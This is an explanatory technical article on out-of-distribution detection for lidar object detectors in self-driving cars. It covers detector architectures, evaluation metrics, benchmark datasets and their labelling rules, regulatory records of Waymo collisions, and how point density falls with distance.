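# Out-of-distribution detection for lidar object detectors

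## How a lidar detector works and how it fails on unfamiliar input

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection for lidar object detectors is the task of raising a warning when a detector encounters an object, or an entire scene, unlike its training data. A lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and many self-driving vehicles carry one or more of them. The detector is a neural network that turns those measurements into labelled 3D boxes around cars, pedestrians and other objects from a short list of classes that its designers fix before training. The detection task in KITTI, an early driving dataset that researchers still use, covers three classes: cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The task in the larger nuScenes dataset covers ten. Neither list includes strollers, wheelchairs, loose mattresses or deer.

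A known object belongs to one of the listed classes (researchers call it "in-distribution", or ID), and any other physical object is unknown (researchers call it "out-of-distribution", or OOD, an anomaly or an outlier). An OOD method assigns a number, the OOD score, to a box, a single laser point or a whole scan. The less the item resembles the training data, the higher its score should be, and the system raises a warning when the score passes a threshold.

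### From laser pulses to points

A spinning lidar has a vertical stack of lasers on a head that turns several times a second. Each laser points at its own fixed angle above or below the horizon and fires short pulses, and the sensor times each echo. The light travels out and back, so the distance to the surface is the speed of light times the delay, divided by two. For example, an echo after 200 nanoseconds means the surface is 30 metres away. The distance, the head's rotation angle and the laser's tilt together give a position (x, y, z). The sensor also records the strength of the echo, called intensity or reflectance.

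One sweep yields a scan, or point cloud, which is an unordered set of points with four numbers each. The scan records shape and reflectance but not colour, and it covers only the side of a solid object that faces the sensor. Some sensors produce far more points than others. The 64-beam lidar used for the Waymo Open Dataset produces about 180,000 points every tenth of a second, and the 32-beam lidar used for nuScenes produces about 30,000 per scan. Points also spread further apart with distance, so a distant pedestrian may be represented by only a handful of them.

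### From points to boxes

The detector turns this set into a list of boxes. Each box is seven numbers: the centre (x, y, z), the length, width and height (l, w, h), and the yaw, which is the rotation about the vertical axis. For each box, the detector also outputs one logit per known class, which is the network's raw output before conversion to a probability. The detectors PointPillars and CenterPoint serve as running examples because much of the OOD work builds on them.

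Lang, Vora and colleagues (2018), in *PointPillars*, divided the ground into squares 16 centimetres on a side and treated everything above a square as one column, or pillar. Most pillars are empty. A 64-beam scan fills only 6,000 to 9,000 of them over the range typical for KITTI, which leaves about 97% of the grid blank. The rest of the method runs as follows:

1. Each point starts with its four numbers and gains five more: its offsets from the average position of the points in its pillar (three numbers) and from the pillar's centre line (two).
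2. A small learned layer converts these nine numbers into 64. Taking the largest value across the pillar's points, one feature at a time, leaves a single 64-number vector per pillar.
3. The program puts the vectors back at their places on the grid. The result has the format of an image, with 64 channels where a photograph has three.
4. An ordinary 2D image network processes this grid at three resolutions and stacks the results. Its output is the bird's-eye-view feature map, a grid seen from above in which each cell holds a vector describing that patch of the scene.
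5. At every cell the last layers start from template boxes called anchors. The car anchor is 1.6 metres wide, 3.9 long and 1.5 high, in two orientations. For each anchor the network outputs class scores and seven corrections to the template's position, size and angle.
6. The program drops boxes whose score falls below a threshold, then removes duplicates. It keeps the best-scoring box, deletes others that overlap it by more than 0.5 (shared area divided by the area the two cover together), and repeats.

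Lang and colleagues ran the whole sequence in 16.2 milliseconds per scan on a desktop graphics card. Every output box starts from a car, pedestrian or cyclist template, so the fixed list of classes affects each box's geometry as well as its label.

CenterPoint, introduced in *Center-based 3D Object Detection and Tracking* (Yin, Zhou and Krähenbühl, 2020), detects objects without templates. It keeps the first half of the pipeline, using either pillars or voxels (small 3D cells, 10 by 10 by 20 centimetres on nuScenes), but changes what comes after the feature map. The network outputs a heatmap for each known class. During training, the target heatmap has a smooth bump at the centre of every labelled object of that class. In use, a cell counts as a detection if its value exceeds those of its eight neighbours, and that value is the confidence. Other output grids, read at the same cell, give the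 object's precise position, height above ground, size, yaw (as a sine and a cosine) and velocity.

An optional second stage refines each box using features from the feature map at the box's centre and four sides. This improved results on the Waymo data but not on nuScenes, which Yin and colleagues attribute to the sparser scans in nuScenes.

In both designs, the detector outputs a box for an object only if the object scores high enough for some known class. Otherwise, the object's points are still in the scan and its vector is still in the feature map, but the detector outputs no box for it.

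### Why a fixed list gives confident errors

Part of the trouble comes from softmax, a common function for turning logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. If the logits for pedestrian, cyclist and car are 3, 1 and −1, softmax gives pedestrian a probability of 0.87. If the evidence for every class is weak and each logit is 6 lower, at −3, −5 and −7, pedestrian still gets 0.87, because only the differences between logits matter. The three probabilities must also add up to one, so no probability is left for an object that belongs to none of the classes.

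Standard PointPillars and CenterPoint use a sigmoid instead, which converts each logit separately. A logit of 3 becomes 0.95 and a logit of −3 becomes 0.05, so the detector can give all its classes low scores at once. It does this for most of any street scene because it is also trained to give background low scores.

The background class doesn't solve the problem, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (Huang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) explains. It is defined as everything that is not on the list, so in principle foreground and background together cover all possible objects and nothing is out of distribution. But the training scans contain only a sample of the background. For an object outside that sample, no training example has fixed which side of the decision boundary it should fall on. If its few dozen points resemble those of a pedestrian, its pedestrian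 score goes up.

An object need not closely resemble a class to be labelled as one. Lang and colleagues reported that their detector easily confused pedestrians with poles and tree trunks, and that in one scene it labelled a pedestrian and a table together as a cyclist. High confidence therefore means that the features are similar to those that went with the label in training. In a sparse scan, objects of many different shapes can produce such features.

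### Four ways to fail

The failure that researchers study most is a detector giving an unknown object a known label. Huang and colleagues found that PointPillars, tested on KITTI, labelled a bike rack as a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.86 and a signboard as a pedestrian with 0.74. They note that such mistakes can make a vehicle brake hard or swerve. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2024) shows a similar error by CenterPoint, which detected a single stroller as a bicycle and several pedestrians. Raising the confidence threshold is a poor remedy, because a threshold high enough to remove the bike rack would presumably remove many real pedestrians too.

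An unknown object may also get no box at all, in which case a method that scores boxes cannot flag it. This is arguably the more dangerous failure, because a planner that relies on boxes then has nothing to brake for. Training can encourage it. If strollers appear in the training scans without labels, training penalises any box drawn around them, and the network learns to treat strollers as background. Partly to avoid this, Kösel and colleagues removed every scene containing their chosen unknown classes from the training set, which discarded roughly 35% of the data.

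Detectors also box background as objects, such as a tree trunk labelled as a pedestrian or, in an example from Huang and colleagues, a traffic cone. Such things may be frequent in the training data, in which case the error is an ordinary false detection and involves nothing new. Whether it belongs under OOD detection depends on the definition. Huang and colleagues include it as part of an eight-way division of objects. Kösel and colleagues leave it out of their evaluation. Their method flagged a signboard that the detector had mistaken for a pedestrian, but this didn't count as a success because signboards were in neither their known nor their unknown classes. The groups also classify bike racks differently, with one treating them as background and the other as a labelled unknown class.

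Finally, the whole scan may differ from the training data even if every object in it is known. Lidars differ in beam arrangement and intensity values, and Huang and colleagues say these differences make it difficult to move data between datasets. Fog, heavy rain or dirt on the sensor's window can also alter a scan. When the whole scan is affected, any box may be wrong, and the detector may have missed objects on any stretch of road that appears empty.

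### Measuring whether a warning works

Researchers judge an OOD method by how well its scores separate unknown objects from known ones. They commonly use four measures, which can give very different results, as an invented example shows. Suppose a detector has drawn boxes around 20 known objects and 4 unknown ones. The unknowns have OOD scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. Four of the knowns score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and the other sixteen score below 0.2.

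AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen unknown scores higher than a randomly chosen known. Four unknowns and 20 knowns make 80 pairs. The unknown at 0.9 outscores all 20 knowns, the one at 0.7 outscores 19, the one at 0.5 outscores 18 and the one at 0.2 outscores 16. The unknown therefore scores higher in 73 of the 80 pairs, an AUROC of 91.3%. Random scores would give 50%.

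Average precision (AP, or AUPR-E in box-level papers) treats unknowns as the positive class. It is the mean of the precision values at each unknown in the ranking. Precision at a given unknown is the share of objects that are unknown, counting from the highest score down to that point. Here the values are 1/1, 2/3, 3/5 and 4/8, so AP is 69.2%.

The missed-unknown rate at 95% known acceptance is the share of unknowns that pass when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the knowns, which here is 19 of the 20. Everything scoring up to 0.6 passes, including two of the four unknowns, at 0.5 and 0.2, so the rate is 50%.

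The false-alarm rate at 95% unknown recall is the share of knowns flagged when the threshold is set to catch at least 95% of the unknowns. With only four unknowns, it must catch all four, which requires lowering it to 0.2. That threshold also flags the knowns at 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, so the false-alarm rate is four out of 20, or 20%.

Papers report both of these last measures as "FPR at 95% TPR", the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate. Box-level papers such as that of Kösel and colleagues treat a known object as the positive, so their FPR-95 is the missed-unknown rate. Papers that score individual lidar points treat an unknown point as the positive, so their FPR@95 is the false-alarm rate. The same scores can give 50% under one convention and 20% under the other, and converting between them requires the full list of scores. The figures are therefore not comparable across the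 two groups of papers.

Unknown objects are also rare, which affects only one of the four measures. The table repeats the example with ten times as many known objects, spread over the scores in the same proportions.

| Measure | 4 unknowns, 20 knowns | 4 unknowns, 200 knowns |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Average precision, unknowns as positives | 69.2% | 34.7% |
| Missed-unknown rate at 95% known acceptance | 50% | 50% |
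| False-alarm rate at 95% unknown recall | 20% | 20% |

Real test data are even more imbalanced. The nuScenes validation set that Kösel and colleagues used has 204,528 labelled known objects and 4,513 unknown ones, about 45 to 1. An average precision much lower than the AUROC may therefore still be good.

The reverse holds for AUPR-S, which is average precision with knowns as the positives. The weakest method in the comparison had an AUROC of 67% but still reached 99.25% on AUPR-S, so that measure is not very informative here. All the figures cover only boxes that match a labelled object. An unknown that the detector never boxed does not count against any method, so the hit rate (the share of labelled objects that got a box) also matters.

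### What official records say about a road case

In May 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) cites 22 incidents as grounds, 17 of them crashes, with no injuries. Some of the vehicles had hit gates and chains. The next month, NHTSA wrote in its letter *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) that several collisions involved "clearly visible objects" that a competent driver would be expected to avoid.

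A year later the company recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the defect notice that US law requires, covers 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024. None of them caused an injury. Every affected vehicle had been running the corrected software for months before the recall.

The record does not establish that the thin chains across driveways were unknown objects to the detector, although they look like typical examples. Waymo attributes the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected or how the Waymo ADS responded" (ADS stands for automated driving system). This wording leaves open whether the detector drew no box around the chains, gave them the wrong label, or detected them correctly and the planning software then handled them badly. The company entered "not reported"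 in the field for the cause. Waymo's vehicles also carry cameras and radar, so even a confirmed perception failure would not be a failure of a lidar detector alone.

An earlier recall, covering 672 vehicles, gives a little more detail. On 21 May 2024, a Waymo vehicle pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley struck a wooden utility pole. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could happen only if the map lacked a hard road edge between the pole and the driving surface, the pole was in the vehicle's path with nothing else nearby to steer around, and the perception system gave the pole "a low damage score". The system had evidently detected something but underestimated the harm of hitting it. The notice does not explain how the system computes that score or what label, if any, it gave the pole.

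NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025, citing both recalls, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). Later filings have the same ambiguity. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes vehicles driving into freeway construction zones to wrong priorities among hazards "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone. Notices like these can't be used to estimate how often unknown objects cause crashes.

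In 2018, a test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the vehicle's system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian.

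## Deciding what counts as unknown and obtaining test data

Unknown objects are harder to define for a lidar detector than unknown inputs are for a network that reads handwritten digits, where any picture without a digit counts. The detector's background class already includes everything that is not on its list of object classes. To test out-of-distribution detection, researchers therefore have to choose which background objects count as unknown, then find scans in which those objects are labelled. Research groups have made different choices, so the same rubbish bin can be an anomaly in one dataset and irrelevant in another.

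### Eight types of object

Huang and colleagues define unknowns relative to the listed classes alone. They sort objects into eight types according to whether the object belongs to a listed class (foreground) or not (background), whether the training data represent it, and whether the detector draws a box around it. A dataset recorded only in Europe, for example, would not represent objects that nobody sells there. Most of the examples below are theirs.

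| Type | Object | In the training data? | Boxed? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foreground | Yes | Yes | An ordinary car, detected |
| 2 | Foreground | Yes | No | An ordinary car, missed |
| 3 | Foreground | No | Yes | A cyclist with a dog on his back |
| 4 | Foreground | No | No | A person in a costume, missed |
| 5 | Background | Yes | Yes | A common traffic cone boxed as a pedestrian |
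| 6 | Background | Yes | No | A common bush, ignored |
| 7 | Background | No | Yes | An uncommon bike rack boxed as a person |
| 8 | Background | No | No | A mattress on the road, missed |

Everything from the third row down counts as out of distribution in this scheme. Huang and colleagues aim to flag only cases where the detector outputs a box to score. These are unusual members of known classes and background that the detector mistakes for a known object. They leave missed foreground objects to separate research on false negatives, and they do not count confusion between two known classes as OOD.

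They set aside undetected background on the grounds that it affects neither the detector's performance nor any later task. That holds for a bush beside the road but not for a mattress in the lane, which falls in the same half of the table because "background" here means only "not on the list". The scheme groups things a vehicle can safely ignore with things nobody thought to list, and much of the later disagreement about test data stems from this grouping.

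Other groups target different rows. Kösel and colleagues want to find unlisted objects that a detector should notice but currently gives a known label. They contrast this with LS-VOS, an earlier method for flagging boxes in places where no object belongs. Anomaly segmentation scores individual lidar points and needs no boxes, so its datasets cover unlisted objects whether or not the detector finds them. Open-set detection, which outputs boxes labelled "unknown", can in principle cover the same objects.

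Unusual members of known classes get the least attention. Huang and colleagues name them as a target but leave inserting them into test scans to future work. These objects are also awkward to score. When a method by Kösel and colleagues flagged a mail delivery truck, the benchmark counted this as an error because trucks are a known class. They argue that the warning was still sound because the vehicle looked so unlike the other trucks.

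### Inserting objects into real scans

The easiest way to obtain an unknown object with exact labels is to add one to an existing scan. Huang and colleagues gathered the lidar points of individual objects from four sources. Some came from CARLA, an open driving simulator, and some were objects that the KITTI benchmark ignores. Others were pieces of KITTI background that the detector had mistaken for pedestrians, which the team sorted by hand into potted plants, bike racks and three kinds of sign. The rest were motorcycles, scooters, diggers and excavators labelled "vehicle" in the Waymo dataset.

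They adjusted the intensity values to KITTI's distribution and then added the object's points to a randomly chosen KITTI scan. They kept the object at its original distance from the sensor, so that it had a plausible number of points for its position, but chose its direction at random. They did not delete the points behind it, which a solid object would have blocked. They justified this by saying that the detector's training scans already contained such pasted objects, since pasting known objects into scans is a standard way to enlarge the training data.

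An insertion was kept only if the new object did not overlap an existing one, the boxes around the original objects did not change, and the detector boxed the new object with a confidence above 0.3. Because of the confidence check, every inserted object has a box to score, so the test set contains no unknowns that the detector missed. The check also ties the data to one detector, although Huang and colleagues observed that several detectors made the same mistakes on the same objects.

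Kösel and colleagues argue that the pasted objects are recognisable as pasted because there is no gap in the points behind them and their intensities differ from those nearby. A method could use these clues to score well and then do worse on a real road. Huang and colleagues list unrealistic intensity and careless placement as limitations of their own work. They also found that the best-scoring method changed with the source of the inserted objects, so a result on one collection is weak evidence of how a method will perform on another.

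A newer procedure deals with most of these complaints. Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026), in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, inserted computer models of 29 object types from ModelNet, a library of 3D shapes. It works like this:

1. The program covers the surface of a model with points, then rotates and rescales it.
2. It sets the object on a flat surface within 50 metres of the sensor.
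3. It projects the scan and the object onto a range image, a grid with one row per laser and 2,048 columns of viewing directions, and keeps only the nearest point in each cell. This removes the street behind the object and the object's own far side. It also thins the object's points to the pattern that the sensor would have produced.
4. It converts the grid back into 3D points and computes an intensity for each point on the object.

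The intensity is i = ρ × max(0, −n·r) / d², where ρ is the reflectivity of the material, d is the distance, n is the direction the surface faces and r is the direction of the laser beam. The term max(0, −n·r) is 1 for a surface that squarely faces the sensor and falls to 0 for one seen edge-on. A glazed bathtub has a reflectivity of 0.60 and a glass box 0.20, so the bathtub returns three times as much light at the same distance and angle. Doubling the distance to either object cuts its return to a quarter. The program then scales the values to the average intensity of the scan and adds a little noise.

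Mosco and colleagues did this for the validation scans of three datasets: nuScenes, SemanticPOSS and SemanticKITTI (KITTI recordings with a class label on every point). Each has a "single" version, in which about 40% of scans have one inserted object on the road, and a "multi" version, in which about 60% of scans have one to four inserted objects on roads, pavements and parking areas. The modified nuScenes dataset, nuScenes-OoD, is easily confused with the nuScenes OOD benchmark of Kösel and colleagues, which has no inserted objects.

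The inserted objects are still odd ones, such as pianos, toilets and wardrobes, and the unsuitable ones are resized to stand in for debris. Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) add in *DriveOSS* that no insertion fully reproduces the reflections, occlusions and noise of a physical object.

Mosco and colleagues say they selected object types absent from the original training sets, but at least two of them seem to occur there. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) shows a potted plant and a small table as examples of SemanticKITTI's catch-all label, "other-object". Flower pots and tables make up 8% of the objects inserted in the single version of SemanticKITTI-OoD.

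Two other benchmarks, AnoVox and SDAC, use CARLA to simulate the whole scene. Simulation can supply any number of anomalies, but Yan and colleagues note that simulated scans still differ from measured ones. One difference is intensity, which CARLA computes from distance alone, according to Mosco and colleagues. A mirror and a black tyre at the same range would then have the same intensity.

### Holding out rare classes

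Some datasets contain labelled objects that the official detection task leaves out. In nuScenes, these objects belong to the void classes, and Kösel and colleagues treated nine of those classes as unknown. This approach doesn't require altering the test scans, so the objects' shadows, intensities and positions are real.

The classes are very uneven, however. Of the 4,513 unknown objects in the validation set, 3,332 are "pushable-pullable", so a score on this benchmark mostly reflects performance on that class. Another 620 are debris, and the remaining 561 are 274 bicycle racks, 131 strollers, 73 police vehicles, 37 animals, 30 ambulances and 16 personal mobility devices. The ninth class, wheelchairs, does not occur.

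Even these counts overstate the variety, because each object is counted again in every scan it appears in. The validation set has 150 scenes of about 20 seconds, with roughly 40 labelled scans in each. A stroller that stayed in view for a whole scene would add about 40 to the stroller count, so the total of 131 could come from as few as four physical strollers.

When Kösel and colleagues removed the training scenes containing these classes, CenterPoint's performance on the known classes fell only slightly. Its mean average precision, the usual measure of detection quality, was 54.06, against 55.61 for the official version.

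In *HD-OOD3D*, Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette (2024) considered nuScenes too sparse for testing the detection of unknown objects, and noted that only one in four of its evaluation scans contains one. They considered KITTI even less suitable. An earlier study by Cen and colleagues had held out KITTI's vans and trucks as unknowns, but both are vehicles and cover little of the range of objects a car might encounter. That study's other test set is private and has only 600 unknown objects.

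Soum-Fontez and colleagues instead used Argoverse 2, a driving dataset recorded with two 32-beam lidars. They kept fifteen classes as known and treated eleven as unknown: motorcyclist, motorcycle, wheeled rider, school bus, articulated bus, truck cab, message board trailer, mobile pedestrian crossing sign, stroller, wheelchair and dog. They describe these as the rarest 5% of classes, but by their own lists the eleven make up 42% of the 26 classes and about 2% of the labelled objects (28,271, against 1,391,546 known ones).

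They score only the scans that contain at least one unknown object. This choice alone raised their method's average precision from 12.6% to 20.0% by removing many known objects that could have caused false alarms. Most of the labelled unknowns are still left out of the score, because in their comparison the detector produced a matching box for only 24.1% of the unknown objects in Argoverse 2 and 12.9% of those in nuScenes.

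### Recording real obstacles

Neither approach supplies many of the objects that drivers swerve around, such as ladders and buckets. These objects are rare on any one drive but not on the roads as a whole. Nekrasov and colleagues cite an estimate by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research body, that road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes a year between 2011 and 2014.

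CODA was an early attempt to collect real cases. Its images and scans come from the validation sets of existing datasets, and its lidar portion has three parts, drawn from KITTI, nuScenes and the Chinese dataset ONCE. The labels are boxes, and the scans are single frames rather than sequences. Nekrasov and colleagues object that some of its anomalies, such as traffic cones and barriers, may also appear in the training data. Cones and barriers are two of the ten known classes in the nuScenes detection task. The counts are also consistent with the objection, because the nuScenes part has 1,125 anomalies in 134 scans, more than eight per scan, which is a lot for objects that are meant to be unusual.

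For STU, Nekrasov and colleagues recorded their own data with a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras. Several hours of ordinary driving produced two usable sequences, one of them showing a bucket on a highway, and they staged the other 68. They did this on quiet, slow roads with four people: a spotter at either end, a third person to put the object down, and a fourth to drive past it at no more than 50 km/h. If a spotter reported an approaching vehicle, they stopped recording and removed the object. The props included chairs, ladders, helmets, pillows, stuffed animals, a computer monitor and a surfboard.

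Labelling was slower than recording. Three annotators worked eight hours a week for several months, spending about four hours on the first pass over each scene and two more on corrections, or about 420 hours for the 70 sequences. A typical STU scan has about 100,000 points, of which only a few dozen belong to an anomaly, and most anomalous objects are less than a metre high. The benchmark leaves out objects with fewer than five points. The annotators labelled anomalies as far away as 150 metres, but the benchmark also leaves out everything beyond 50 metres because SemanticKITTI, the main training set, has labels only up to that distance.

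STU also contains far fewer different obstacles than scans. It has 9,982 scans, but no sequence has more than nine obstacles, so the whole dataset has at most 630, and the true number must be well below that.

STU was recorded only on clear days. DriveOSS, which Yan and colleagues released in 2026, adds night, cloud, rain and snow, using the same model of lidar and six cameras. It has 12,661 annotated scans in 52 sequences. Of these sequences, 19 contain no anomalies and are used for training and for checking ordinary performance. The other 33, with 8,037 scans, contain obstacles that the team placed on or beside the road or came across while driving. These include cardboard boxes, office chairs, shopping carts, backpacks and fallen signs. The two groups share no recording locations, so a method cannot benefit from memorising a street.

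The dataset has only four anomaly sequences each for night, rain and snow, two for validation and two for testing. Clear weather supplies 77% of the anomalous points in the test set, so a method could do badly in snow and barely change its overall score. Even a separate score for snow would be based on just two test sequences, and nobody could tell the effect of the snow from the effect of the particular objects in them.

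The table sets the sizes side by side. "Single" and "multi" refer to the two versions of the inserted datasets.

| Test set | Origin of the unknowns | Laser beams | Scans | Labelled unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes OOD benchmark | Rare classes | 32 | 6,019 | 4,513 |
| Argoverse 2 split | Rare classes | 2 × 32 | 23,547 before filtering | 28,271 |
| nuScenes-OoD | Inserted models | 32 | 6,019 | 2,398 single, 7,268 multi |
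| SemanticPOSS-OoD | Inserted models | 40 | 500 | 196 single, 586 multi |
| SemanticKITTI-OoD | Inserted models | 64 | 4,071 | 1,634 single, 4,894 multi |
| CODA, KITTI part | Existing recordings | 64 | 309 | 399 |
| CODA, nuScenes part | Existing recordings | 32 | 134 | 1,125 |
| CODA, ONCE part | Existing recordings | 40 | 1,057 | 4,413 |
| STU | Real obstacles, mostly staged | 128 | 9,982 | At most nine objects per sequence |
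| DriveOSS | Real obstacles, staged and found | 128 | 8,037 | 1,522,748 points |

Two further collections of real anomalies, TOR4D and Rare4D, are proprietary, so outside researchers cannot use them.

### One bin under five labelling rules

Annotated anomalies are scarce partly because of time and road safety, but also because annotators have to decide how to treat the clutter of an ordinary street. SemanticKITTI's "other-object" label causes most of the difficulty. It covers benches, rubbish bins, advertising posts and whatever else fits no proper class. These objects appear many times in the training data, but a network trained on SemanticKITTI has no class for them, so they are neither known nor new.

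Nekrasov and colleagues count an object as an anomaly if its kind does not occur in the training data. To choose props for STU, they went through the "other-object" examples in the training data, as well as the debris and pushable-pullable objects in the nuScenes training set, and picked props that matched none of them. An indoor rubbish bin standing in the road is an anomaly, for example, because the training data have no indoor bins. Annotators mark an ordinary roadside bin "unlabeled" instead, and the evaluation skips it.

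In DriveOSS, whether an object counts as unknown depends on where it is. Yan and colleagues label any object outside their 19 known classes as an outlier if it stands on the drivable surface or immediately next to it, including on the kerb. They label permanent fixtures away from the road, such as bus shelters, benches and bins on the far side of the pavement, as "other-object" and exclude them from the evaluation. Moving a bin a few metres can therefore change its category. As stated, the rule does not define "immediately next to" in metres, so some cases must depend on the annotator's judgement, although a second annotator checks every sequence.

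The next table applies each set of rules to a bin and to an advertising board. "Not scored" means that a warning on the object would not affect a method's score.

| Test set | Roadside bin | Advertising board |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI with inserted objects | Unknown if the detector boxes it | Unknown if the detector boxes it; sidewalk signs are among the inserted objects |
| nuScenes OOD benchmark | Presumably unknown if it has wheels (pushable-pullable), otherwise not scored | Not scored |
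| Argoverse 2 split | Not scored, as no class fits | Known if it qualifies as a "sign", otherwise not scored |
| STU | Not scored; an indoor bin on the road is an anomaly | Not scored |
| DriveOSS | Anomaly on or beside the drivable surface, not scored farther away | Anomaly on or beside the drivable surface, not scored farther away |

The STU rule gives a clean test of novelty, but it leaves one kind of false alarm out of the scores. Nekrasov and colleagues checked the output of their baseline methods for familiar objects that the annotators had overlooked, and noticed that the methods reacted strongly to "other-object" items. They marked those as unlabeled too, so that the reactions would not distort the scores. On a real street with many bins and advertising posts, the same reactions would cause frequent warnings, which the published false-alarm rates don't count. The excluded share may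 be large, since anomalies make up 0.03% of the points in STU and known classes 36.9%, which leaves about 63% with neither label.

The DriveOSS rule is closer to what a driver cares about, since drivers need to avoid a bin on the kerb whether or not the network has seen bins before. But under this rule, an anomaly need not be new to the network. Yan and colleagues list small bins and advertising signs as typical anomalies, yet they trained their models partly on SemanticKITTI, which contains bins. A method that looks only for unfamiliar shapes could therefore lose points for correctly treating a bin as familiar.

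### Whether rare labelled classes are truly unknown

Kösel and colleagues defend the use of held-out classes by arguing that rare objects in a dataset, like outliers on the road, seldom appear. Nekrasov and colleagues, however, insist that an anomaly test needs objects that cannot have occurred in training, even unlabeled. They list the box-level studies among those that look for anomalies in the validation recordings of ordinary datasets. For open-set methods, they allow the object to appear in the training scans as long as it has no class of its own.

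This objection is weak against the nuScenes benchmark, because Kösel and colleagues removed the training scenes in question. It is stronger against the Argoverse 2 split. In their main comparison, Soum-Fontez and colleagues trained the added classifier on labelled examples of the "unknown" classes, and one of their alternatives deliberately keeps training scans that contain such objects. "Unknown" then means only that the base detector has no class for the object.

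Removing the scenes makes the test less realistic in another way, though. Kösel and colleagues could find the scenes to discard because annotators had already labelled the strollers and bicycle racks in them. Engineers whose training data contains unlabelled strollers can't find those scenes this way, and their detector may have learnt to treat strollers as background. A benchmark with cleaned training data therefore probably makes unknown objects look easier to detect than they are in practice.

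Some held-out classes may also differ little from the known ones. The Argoverse 2 split treats school buses and motorcyclists as unknown but buses and bicyclists as known. The nuScenes benchmark treats police cars as unknown, although in lidar data, which does not record colour, they look like cars with a bar on the roof. If a detector labels a school bus as a bus and the OOD method raises no warning, the benchmark records a missed unknown even though the vehicle behaves sensibly. An average over all unknown classes does not distinguish this error from mistaking a ladder for a pedestrian.

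Held-out classes are also limited to those somebody thought to label, so Kösel and colleagues' method got no credit for flagging an unlabelled signboard. Staging obstacles avoids this limit, but the choice of objects then reflects the researchers' own idea of what might lie in a road. The staged objects in STU include yoga mats and swimming noodles. Only obstacles that a recording vehicle meets by chance depend on neither the labelling nor the researchers' expectations. DriveOSS includes some of these, and STU has two sequences of them.

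## How distance, scan pattern and sensor mounting change the point cloud

A method can assess an obstacle only if laser pulses hit it. The number of pulses that hit it depends on its distance, the beam angles and the sensor's height. The test sets described so far differ in all three.

### Point spacing and distance

Neighbouring beams spread apart as they travel. At distance d, the vertical gap between them is about d × Δθ, where Δθ is the small angle between them in radians. The 128-beam lidar used for STU and DriveOSS covers 45 degrees vertically. If its beams are evenly spaced, they are about 0.35 degrees apart, or 0.31 metres apart at a distance of 50 metres. A 32-beam sensor that covers about 41 degrees, roughly the layout used for nuScenes, has 1.33 degrees between beams. At 50 metres that gap is 1.16 metres, large enough for a bucket to fit between two beams without either hitting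 it.

The number of beams does not determine the angle between them. Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MR-LiDAR*, worked out the beam angles of four sensors from recorded scans. The 32-beam sensor had only 0.99 degrees between beams, which is a gap of 0.86 metres at a distance of 50 metres.

Points spread sideways as well. If the head turns through an angle Δφ between pulses, the sideways gap is d × Δφ, and an object of width w and height h receives about

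N = (w × h) / (d² × Δθ × Δφ)

points. Both gaps grow with distance, so an object twice as far away gets a quarter of the points. The table applies the formula to a box 0.3 metres wide and 0.3 metres high, and assumes that each laser fires 1,024 times per turn (Δφ = 0.35 degrees).

| Distance | Vertical gap, 32 beams | Vertical gap, 128 beams | Average points on the box, 32 beams | Average points on the box, 128 beams |
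|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.23 m | 0.06 m | 6.3 | 24 |
| 20 m | 0.46 m | 0.12 m | 1.6 | 5.9 |
| 30 m | 0.70 m | 0.19 m | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| 50 m | 1.16 m | 0.31 m | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| 92 m | 2.14 m | 0.57 m | 0.07 | 0.28 |

An average of 0.25 points per scan means that about three scans in four contain no point on the box. A sensor that fires twice as often per turn doubles the counts, but it reaches any given count at a distance only 41% greater, because counts fall with the square of distance.

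The number of points needed depends on the task. The STU benchmark ignores objects with fewer than five points, and this box is down to five at about 22 metres from the 128-beam sensor and 11 metres from the 32-beam sensor. Cui and colleagues' annotators could not reliably determine the position and orientation of a vehicle or bicycle from fewer than 40 points, and the box would have that many only within 8 metres of the 128-beam sensor. Beyond about 30 metres, even that sensor gets only two or three points on the box. These may show that something is sticking up from the road, but they show almost nothing about its shape, so no single-scan method can tell whether the object is of a familiar kind. Bigger objects get more points at the same distance, and a standing adult would still get about nine at 50 metres.

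### Stopping distance and results by distance

A vehicle travelling at 100 km/h needs about 92 metres to stop if it takes one second to react (27.8 metres) and then brakes at 6 m/s² (64.3 metres). The STU benchmark scores nothing beyond 50 metres, a distance in which the vehicle could stop from about 69 km/h under the same assumptions.

Within that limit, performance falls quickly with distance. The supplements by Nekrasov and colleagues and by Mosco and colleagues give average precision by distance on STU's validation set. The table shows three of the methods.

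| Method | 0–10 m | 10–20 m | 20–30 m | 30–40 m | 40–50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network by Mosco and colleagues | 40.77% | 44.07% | 5.51% | 0.21% | 0.02% |
| Ensemble of three networks | 7.63% | 8.49% | 3.42% | 0.38% | 0.03% |
| Largest logit of one network | 2.25% | 1.53% | 1.20% | 0.27% | 0.01% |

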